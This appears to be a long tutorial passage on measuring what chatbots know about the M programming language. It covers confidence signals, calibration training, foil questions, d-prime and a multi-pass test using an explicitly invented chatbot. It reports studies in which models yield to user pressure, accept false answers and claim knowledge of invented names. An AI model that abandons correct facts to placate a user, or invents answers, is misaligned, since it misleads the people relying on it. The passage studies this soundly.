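Xia and colleagues also let the models reply "TOT" if they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or "DK" if they didn't know it, instead of giving a word. In the unilateralism example, Qwen2.5-72B first answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected that answer and asked again, it replied that it didn't know the word. This was false ignorance, if giving one letter counts as asking another way.

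To see whether "TOT" carried information, they compared its use on words that a model recognised and words that it didn't. The odds ratio is

odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Here *a* is the share of recognised failures on which the model replies "TOT", and *b* is the share of unrecognised ones. If both are 60%, the odds ratio is 1 and the reply doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 30%, the odds ratio is 3.5.

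The ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. It was 0.90 when the researchers asked in a new conversation instead of after a rejected answer. The data don't suggest a strong relationship, but a modest one remains possible, partly because each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised failures in English.

How often a model replied "TOT" depended mainly on its family. In a wider test of 14 models on 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B gave that reply 4 times and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times. Mistral could name 61% of the words, so most of its "TOT" replies were for words it could name. The replies also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Llama 3.1 70B, with the same weights in both tests, replied "TOT" to 10 English definitions in new conversations, but to 78% of its recognised failures after the researchers had rejected its first answer.

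### Ratings, probabilities and agreement on the same words

The same study compared several signals for predicting whether a model would fail to name a word. Each range covers four models in two languages.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.72–0.84 |
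| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |

The researchers measured agreement by entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … )

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the 20 attempts that gave each answer. *H* is zero if all 20 agree and rises as the answers become more varied. High entropy means the model may be guessing.

Part of the gap between stated confidence and the other signals comes from how the question was asked. Before any attempt, Xia and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that it could pick the word from four options. Models usually could, so a high rating might be justified even for a word the model couldn't name. P(True) has an advantage because it judges an actual answer. The fairest comparison is with the probability of "Yes", which concerns the same ability and also needs no answer. This probability did better than the stated rating, but not by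 a wide margin.

Stated ratings also failed to separate recognised from unrecognised failures, the distinction they were meant to capture, with an AUC of only 0.48–0.56. None of the other signals separated them reliably either. P(True) and agreement can therefore indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but not whether the model has the right one stored.

Agreement can still mislead, as it did in the unilateralism example. All 21 attempts gave the same wrong word, so the entropy was zero.

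These signals may in large part detect how difficult the word is. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures with an AUC of 0.86–0.93, better than any signal from the model itself. Hidden-state probes reached 0.58–0.72. The signals may still be useful to someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers, but this result is a reason not to describe them as self-knowledge.

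### Stated confidence in newer models

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and later commercial models can do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. A quarter of the questions test exact recall of well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The rest cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

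The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *y*)²

Here *q* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Some of the results:

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
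| GPT-5, standard setting | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low setting | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random baseline, but that doesn't prove all five were badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than random guessing at 25%. Flash-Lite was certainly badly calibrated, because it scored above 0.25, and a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never higher than that.

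Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173), so its varying confidence did carry information. Some of that information may have come from telling calculations apart from unknowable questions, much as a model might rate all its Python answers above all its M answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on all four types of question. Like the other Claude models, it almost never declined to answer, and expressed doubt by stating lower probabilities instead. The format may have encouraged this by asking for both an answer and a probability. A programmer could use the same format to get a best guess and a warning from a chatbot that would otherwise reply "I don't know".

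AUC figures for commercial models vary with the task. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.751 for a Gemini model's stated confidence on medical exam questions. It also reports that stated confidence tended to work better where accuracy was higher. That would make it less useful for obscure facts, which models get wrong more often, but the pattern rests on six combinations of model and task and could be chance.

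*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found a case where P(True) did worse than stated confidence, contrary to the usual pattern. A Gemini model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.812, while P(True) scored 0.507, almost exactly chance. The questions were about tables in the prompt, so they tested reading more than memory. Gemini was also the only one of five models whose stated confidence did much better than chance. Its stated confidence averaged 89%, while the other models' averaged 95–99%, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad.

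Overconfidence persists in some stronger models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six developers on questions with outside evidence. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating, 120 were rated above 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The test was not closed-book, but it shows that a capable model can still give nearly the same rating to right and wrong answers.

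Some recent systems report a probability for each option. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), these probabilities had an AUC of 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Of the 979 answers it rated at 90% or higher, 26 (2.7%) were wrong. Another system, Solar Decide, got about 11% of its answers at that level wrong, so the same stated confidence can correspond to different error rates in different models.

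Confidence scores can be useful for ranking answers even when they are badly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.811 for Microsoft-Decision-1, but a calibration error of 0.331. This means that when answers are grouped by confidence, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 33 percentage points on average. A user who took the scores literally would trust the model far too much, but could still use them to check its least confident answers first.

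### Training models to state better numbers

The usual training for reasoning models rewards right answers and ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it states 70%, its expected reward is 0.49, the highest possible for that answer. In general, stating confidence *p* in an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero.

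They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. They then tested it on that task and six others, including the factual question sets SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | AUC, same task | Calibration error, same task | AUC, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
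| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the original task hardly changed, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward. So poor verbal confidence comes at least partly from how developers train models, and they can improve it. The improvement in ranking carried over to other tasks. Calibration carried over less well, with an average error of 21 points on the new tasks, and M would be a new task too. The averages also include maths and science questions, so they don't isolate recall.

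Agreement between a model's repeated answers is often a better signal than its self-reported confidence, so training the model to report that agreement seems an obvious alternative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The version specified in advance failed, and only a later modification worked.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor check

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" gives it no new information about M, and its reply is hard to interpret. If it changes its answer, it may have found a mistake or may just be giving way to the user. If it repeats its answer, it may be staying consistent with what it has already written.

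Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied a stronger form of pressure. They started with factual questions that a model had answered correctly under two different wordings. They then insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four messages, first contradicting the model and eventually appealing to authority. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer for 300 of 313 questions, and the larger Qwen 3.5 9B for 159 of 287. Accepting it doesn't show that the models lacked the facts, because they had given the right answers minutes earlier.

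For 46 of the false answers that Llama had accepted, the researchers asked the original question again after different versions of the conversation. Each time, they told the model to disregard earlier claims and answer from its own knowledge.

| Conversation before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the false correction | 16 |
| Only the original question and Llama's right answer | 32 |
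| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None | 41 |

With the neutral history, Llama recovered almost all the facts it had seemed to lose. Telling it to disregard earlier claims evidently wasn't enough while those claims remained in the conversation. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no statistically reliable difference in this test, so the measured size of the effect applies only to Llama, a small model. One DeepSeek model accepted the false answer on 62 of 67 questions in the main experiment, yet answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation.

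The wording of the pressure also matters. When contradicted in twelve other ways, the models accepted false answers less often, by 13 to 29 percentage points on average depending on the model. After ordinary disagreement, Llama gave 32 right answers out of 47 in the same conversation and 39 in a new one, a much smaller gap. A bare "are you sure?" is milder than anything in the main experiment, and Dutta and colleagues didn't measure its effect. If a model changes its answer after that question, the programmer still can't tell whether the change is a correction or politeness.

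Challenging an "I don't know" has a similar problem. Asking "Are you sure you don't know why people stopped using `$NEXT`?" suggests that the user expects an answer, and the chatbot may invent one. Repeating the original question in a new conversation at least removes that pressure.

Starting a new conversation discards anything true that the earlier one contained. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule under which, whenever a model reversed its answer, they asked the question twice in new conversations and kept the result only if both answers agreed. On a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, the rule reduced the number of right final answers from 163 out of 200 to none, because the new conversations no longer contained the correction. A programmer who has already pasted in the right passage from the M manual is therefore better off staying in that conversation to get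 work done, and using a new one only to test what the model remembers.

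## A worked test of a chatbot's knowledge of the M language

A programmer can combine these methods to test what a chatbot knows about M. This example covers 30 common facts and 100 obscure ones, and includes 50 foils, which are questions about invented functions. The facts come from real standards and manuals, but the chatbot is imaginary and its results are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

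### Choosing the facts

Questions about common facts, such as the order of arithmetic, test whether the chatbot knows M at all. Most programming languages multiply before they add, but in the M standard, ANSI's *American National Standard for Information Systems* (1990), all operators that join two values have the same priority and apply from left to right. So `2+3*4` gives 20, not 14. GT.M's *Operators*, a chapter of that system's manual, repeats the rule three times, and WorldVistA's *Operator Precedence*, a public tutorial, teaches it with `1+2*3`, which gives 9. A model has probably had several chances to learn this rule because it appears in tutorials as well as manuals.

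A model asked what `2+3*4` gives in M could guess 20 without knowing the rule, because the question hints that the answer is unusual. The tester can also ask about `2*3+4`, which gives 10 both in M and in ordinary arithmetic. A model that knows the rule gets both right, while one that is guessing at an unusual answer may answer 14 to the second.

The answer key should come from the standard or a vendor's manual. The WorldVistA tutorial also applies the left-to-right rule to operators that act on a single value, such as a minus sign, but the ANSI standard and GT.M both apply those from right to left. A tester who relied on the tutorial would mark some correct answers as wrong.

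Obscure facts are often specific to one implementation. Most of the candidates below come from the *Functions* chapter of the manual for YottaDB, an M system descended from GT.M.

| Question | Answer | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|
| In standard M, what does `$FIND("HIFI","I")` return? | 3 | Yes, as a common fact |
| In YottaDB, what does `$ZDATA` return for an uninitialized alias? | 100 | Yes, as an obscure fact |
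| In YottaDB, what is the greatest length `$ZBITSTR` accepts? | 253,952 | Yes, as an obscure fact |
| In YottaDB, how long can a line of source code be? | 8,192 bytes | No, too easy to guess |
| How many arguments can `$CHAR` take? | 254 in YottaDB, no limit in the standard | Only if the question names YottaDB |
| How long can a string be in M? | At least three answers | No |

The `$FIND` question works well because the obvious guess is wrong. M returns the position after the match, so the correct answer is 3, although the first "I" in "HIFI" is the second character. A model that applies another language's rule will probably answer 2, or 1 if that language counts from zero.

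### A good question and a spoiled one

`$ZBITSTR` creates a string of bits, all set to 0 or all set to 1. A good question about it is "In YottaDB, what is the greatest length, in bits, that `$ZBITSTR` accepts?" The question names the implementation and has a single answer, 253,952, which hardly anyone would guess. A careful tester would add the release number, since a vendor can change the limit.

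"How long can a string be in M?" is a flawed test question because the answer depends on the implementation. The 1990 standard gives 255 characters, which is the minimum that every implementation must support and therefore the most that a portable program can rely on. In GT.M the limit is 1,048,576 bytes, according to mumps.cz's *MAXSTRLEN*, a page about the error message for longer strings. In InterSystems' version of M it is 3,641,144 characters, according to documentation quoted in a reply to Rajamohan (2022), *What is the difference between "MAXSTRING" and "STRINGSTACK" error?*

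Naming GT.M in the question would remove the ambiguity, but the answer would still be easy to guess, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the number of bytes in a megabyte as programmers usually count them. The limit on source lines is also easy to guess, since YottaDB accepts lines of up to 8,192 bytes, which is 2¹³. InterSystems' figure would make a better question, but the question would have to specify that long strings are switched on, because the limit depends on that setting.

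The tester can look for guessable questions by giving the whole set to a programmer who has never used M, or to a very small model, and requiring an answer to every question. Any obscure question that either one gets right is a candidate for removal.

### Inventing foils

Foils test whether the chatbot claims to know things that don't exist. Each foil copies the wording of a real question but replaces the function's name with an invented one. The comparison is fair only if most of the real questions are also about named functions. The chatbot passes if it says that it doesn't know the function or that no such function exists, and fails if it describes what the function does.

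It is hard to invent a fake M function name that no vendor already uses. The standard reserves names beginning with `$Z` for functions that vendors add, so every vendor has its own collection. InterSystems' *ObjectScript Reference* lists `$ZZENKAKU` and `$ZCYC`, which look made up but are real. `$ZSTRIP` is in that reference but not in GT.M's *Functions*, and the reverse is true of `$ZPREVIOUS`.

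A tester might create a foil by adding a Z to `$ORDER`. Neither list of functions contains `$ZORDER`, but InterSystems has a special variable with that name, so the foil would be faulty. `$ZSPLICE` appears in none of these lists, but the tester would still have to check it against YottaDB and the manuals of discontinued M systems. Otherwise, the test could penalize a chatbot for correctly describing a forgotten function.

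Foils should also start with a single dollar sign. In M, two dollar signs mark a function that programmers write themselves, so `$$SPLICE` could exist in somebody's program.

### A precedent with invented bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, used foils to test 57 models' knowledge of bacteria. They made up 200 species names, 50 of each of four kinds:

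| Kind of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two invented Latin-style words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus with an invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus with a real species name | *Temporibacter coli* |

The prompt asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the name wasn't real or the model had no information. Of 11,399 replies, 66% were "NA", 33.6% rated the model's knowledge as limited or higher, and the rest were unusable. The share of invented species that received a rating instead of "NA" ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. It was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4.

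These rates count a rating of "limited" as a false claim, which is harsh for a name like *Mycobacterium ferrum* because a model may know plenty about the genus. On the study's web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues also report rates that count only "moderate" and "extensive" ratings as false claims. By that measure, the best models made false claims at most 0.5% of the time, while the weakest made them for nearly two thirds of the names.

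Giving a model permission to decline may not be enough. Münch and colleagues compared a prompt with no "NA" option, a short prompt that offered one, and a longer prompt that also defined each level of knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, the rate of false claims was 98% without the option, 97.5% with it, and 74% with the definitions as well. A tester of M should likewise define what counts as knowing a function.

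The study also shows why a test needs real items as well as foils. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, GPT-5-nano, the best model at rejecting invented names, answered "NA" about twice as often as most of the others. Some of its success with the foils therefore came from a general tendency to answer "NA". All 22 models gave the same rating to only 91 of the real species. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 species and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for 1,391, a difference that reflects the two models' standards more than their knowledge. GPT-4's ratings also matched the number of Google results for each species much better, with a rank correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini.

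### Scoring the foils with d-prime

Suppose the imaginary chatbot answers 55 of the 100 obscure questions, rightly or wrongly, and claims to know 12 of the 50 foils. A measure called d-prime combines the two rates:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of real items that the chatbot claims to know, here 0.55, and *F* is the share of foils it claims to know, here 0.24. The function *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. *z*(0.55) is 0.126 and *z*(0.24) is −0.706, so *d*′ is about 0.83.

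The formula assumes that each name has some level of familiarity to the model, and that the model answers that it knows a name when that level is above a cutoff. Real names tend to have higher levels than invented ones, and *d*′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Lowering the cutoff makes the model claim to know more names of both kinds, but doesn't make it better at telling them apart.

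| Real items claimed | Foils claimed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 0 |
| 55% | 24% | 0.83 |
| 84% | 56% | 0.84 |
| 55% | 2% | 2.18 |

The models in the second and third rows are about equally good at telling real names from foils, although the third labels more than half of the foils as known. If the bell curves are a fair description, a *d*′ of 0.83 corresponds to an AUC of 0.72, so a random real name would rank as more familiar than a random foil 72% of the time. That is better than chance but poor for a reference source. With only 50 foils, the 95% interval for *d*′ runs from about 0.4 to 1.3.

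If a model claims no foils, *z*(0) is minus infinity, so the formula gives no finite score. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of claims and 1 to each total, which turns 0 out of 50 into 0.5 out of 51.

A good *d*′ shows that the chatbot can tell real M functions from invented ones, but not that its answers about the real ones are right, because even a wrong answer counts as a claim to know the function.

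### The first answer

Before the first question, the tester turns off search and any memory of earlier chats, and removes uploaded files. The tester asks each question in a new conversation, because one question can give away the answer to another and an early mistake can influence later replies. The tester also records the model's name, the date and whether thinking is on, and keeps these the same throughout.

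The imaginary chatbot is prompted to answer from memory and to say so if it doesn't know. It gets 28 of the 30 common facts right, so it clearly knows some M. Of the 100 obscure ones, it gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer 45. That makes it right 73% of the time when it does answer (40 out of 55).

This pass shows what an ordinary user would experience, but it can't show why the chatbot declined 45 questions. The later passes focus on those questions.

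Someone who knows M should grade the replies, or at least check a large sample. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of himself and marked the errors by hand. He then gave five models a list of the known errors to look for in the biographies. Their scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Even with the list, the best grader missed one error in eight.

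Monperrus also describes a reply that needs a grading rule. A Qwen model replied that no widely recognized person with his name existed. He accepts this as true, since he isn't a public figure, but it contains no information about him. Similarly, a chatbot could reply that `$ZBITSTR` isn't a standard M function, which is true of every function whose name begins with `$Z`. The tester should decide in advance to count such a reply as declining to answer.

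### Rewordings and a second language

Next, the tester asks each of the 45 declined questions in three new wordings and once in another language, such as Spanish, without changing the function's name or the implementation. For example, the tester could reword one question as "What is the size limit for bit strings made with `$ZBITSTR` in YottaDB?"

This pass mainly tests the disclaimer. Changes in wording had no significant effect on recall in Calderon and colleagues' study, but models hedged at very different rates in Arabic and English. If the chatbot declines to answer one version and answers most of the others correctly, it has learned the fact, and something in the first wording probably triggered the disclaimer.

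One right answer among the four is much weaker evidence, because each extra attempt is another chance to guess correctly. A chatbot that declines every time may not know the fact, or it may be reacting to something that all the versions share, such as the name of the language. The tester can check whether the name is the cause by asking about "MUMPS" instead of "M".

### Forced answers

In the third pass, the tester asks the same 45 questions in new conversations and requests a best guess, even if the model is unsure. The conversations are new because arguing with a refusal can lead a model to invent an answer.

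The chatbot gets 9 of the 45 right, or 20%. To see how far luck in the choice of questions could have moved that figure, the tester can calculate a 95% interval with Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones for small samples:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are right, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 right out of 45, the interval runs from 11% to 34%. For the first pass, with 40 right out of 55, it runs from 60% to 83%.

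When forced to answer questions it had declined, the chatbot was right 20% of the time, compared with 73% for questions it answered freely. This gap shows that its "I don't know" is informative. If it had declined questions at random, the two rates should have been about the same. If it could easily have recalled most of the facts it said it didn't know, its forced answers should have been right much more than 20% of the time.

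Declining was also sensible. Under the net score that AA-Omniscience uses, the chatbot earned 25 points in the first pass (40 right minus 15 wrong). If it had guessed on the other 45, it would have had 49 right and 51 wrong, for a score of −2.

Even so, up to 9 of the 45 disclaimers were false ignorance, though some of the nine correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If a programmer who has never used M gets 5% of these questions right when made to guess, luck would account for about two of the nine. Asking the nine questions again is a better check, because a model that got 253,952 by guessing almost certainly won't guess it again.

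A wrong forced answer can still hide a recall failure, which the next two passes look for.

### Four options

The chatbot now gets the 36 questions it got wrong when forced to answer, each with four options. The right answer appears equally often in each position, in case the chatbot tends to pick one position. The wrong options have to look as plausible as the right one. If the right answer is 253,952, round numbers or powers of two would stand out, but 237,568 and 245,760 would not, because, like the right answer, they are multiples of 8,192.

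The chatbot picks the right option 15 times. Pure guessing would give 9, a quarter of 36. It would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot recognized 6 answers, because a model that recognizes some of them guesses only on the rest. If it recognizes *K* answers out of *n* and guesses evenly among *m* options otherwise, the expected number of right answers *R* is

*R* = *K* + (*n* − *K*)/*m*

Solving for *K* gives

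*K* = (*R* − *n*/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

With 15 right, *K* is (15 − 9)/0.75, or 8. The chatbot recognized about 8 answers and showed no sign of knowing the other 28, of which it guessed 7 correctly.

The estimate of 8 is uncertain, with a 95% interval for *K* of about 1 to 16. Guessing alone would produce 15 or more right answers about 2% of the time, so the chatbot probably recognized something. The formula also assumes that a model that doesn't recognize the answer chooses evenly among all four options. If it could always rule out one wrong option, guessing would succeed a third of the time and the estimate would drop to 4.5. If it could rule out two, guessing would give 18 right answers on average, and the 15 would not be evidence of recognition.

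The calculation also doesn't show which 8 of the 15 answers the chatbot recognized. To find out, the tester could repeat each question with the options in different orders. Recognizing an answer doesn't prove that the chatbot can recall it, so these 8 count as false ignorance only if the chatbot can also produce the answers without seeing the options.

### The manual with the answer removed

The tester can also supply the part of the manual that leads up to the fact, since in WikiProfile surrounding text helped models produce facts they had stored. For `$ZBITSTR`, the chatbot would see YottaDB's description of the function up to the words "arguments that exceed the maximum length of" and would have to fill in the number. This pass covers all 36 questions from the previous one, because the tester doesn't know which answers were guesses.

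Removing only the sentence that states the answer often isn't enough, because the chatbot can still pass by reading the examples. YottaDB's entry on `$FIND` states the rule about the position after the match, then shows it in several examples with results. The entry on `$ZDATA` lists the codes, then repeats them in sample output.

As with the Arabic facts, the tester needs a control for guessing. Here, the control is a set of passages about features that the vendor added after the model's training cutoff. Manuals sometimes record the release in which a feature appeared. For example, YottaDB's manual lists r1.30 as the release that added conversion between decimal and hexadecimal numbers.

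If the model succeeds much more often than it does on the control passages, that is evidence that it has stored the facts, but it doesn't show that a user could get them by asking ordinary questions. If the model fails, that doesn't show that it never saw the facts.

### A second model

Finally, the tester gives the whole set, including the foils, to a model from another developer, mainly to test the questions. If the second model correctly answers many of the items the first one missed, those questions are answerable, and enough public text about the facts exists for a model to learn them.

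When both models fail, the tester should check the wording and the answer key before concluding anything about the models. Models share many of their gaps, so a second failure adds little evidence. If both give the same wrong answer, they may have confused M with another language, or the answer may be right for a different version of M. For example, both might answer 255 when asked about string length in GT.M.

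The second model can't show what the first one has stored, because a fact covered well in one developer's training text may be missing from the other's.

### Why repeated failure proves little

The tester may want to settle the remaining doubts by asking each question many times. Suppose the chatbot gives no right answer to a question in 20 attempts. It is tempting to conclude that it can't produce the fact, but a model that succeeds 14% of the time would also fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). In general, the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at the usual 95% level, is

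highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But the limit applies to each question separately. If the chatbot could answer each of the 28 remaining questions 14% of the time, it would still probably fail all 20 attempts on one or two of them.

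The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the wording stays the same. From a hundred failures with one wording, the tester learns little about how the model would respond to a passage from the manual. An occasional success is equally hard to interpret, because a model that guesses at random among seven plausible answers will also be right 14% of the time.

Repetition is also the most laborious part of the test. Asking each of the 36 questions twenty times takes 720 prompts, more than all the other passes combined. A tester can automate them through the developer's API, but the model may behave differently there because a chat product usually adds its own instructions.

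### Reading the results

The overall numbers show how the chatbot tends to behave. To find out why it declined a particular question, the tester has to compare that question's results across the passes. The table gives the most likely explanations, and its last column gives a way to check each one.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Declines at first, but the forced answer is right and stays the same when repeated | Trained disclaimer over a fact the model can recall | Ask again after a few unrelated questions, and see whether the disclaimer disappears |
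| Declines in some wordings or languages and answers correctly in the others | Trained disclaimer that depends on a cue in the question | Change one word at a time, such as "M" to "MUMPS" |
| Forced answer is wrong, but the model picks the right option in every order | Recall failure or partial knowledge | Use harder wrong options, then the manual passage |
| Fails every question, but completes the passage, and does so far more often than for facts newer than its training | Stored but not recalled | Turn thinking on, or ask the question in reverse |
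| Fails every pass, with guesses that vary from run to run | Probably never learned | Try more cues, then rely on the manual |
| Gives the same wrong answer every time | Confusion with another language or another version of M | Look for the answer in other manuals, and name the version more clearly |
| Declines common facts as well as obscure ones | General habit of hedging about M, or very little knowledge of it | Force answers to the common facts |
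| Claims foils about as often as real functions | Willingness to answer has little to do with knowledge | Check every answer against a manual |
| Both models fail the same question | Faulty question, or a gap that the models share | Check the wording and the answer key, then try a third model |
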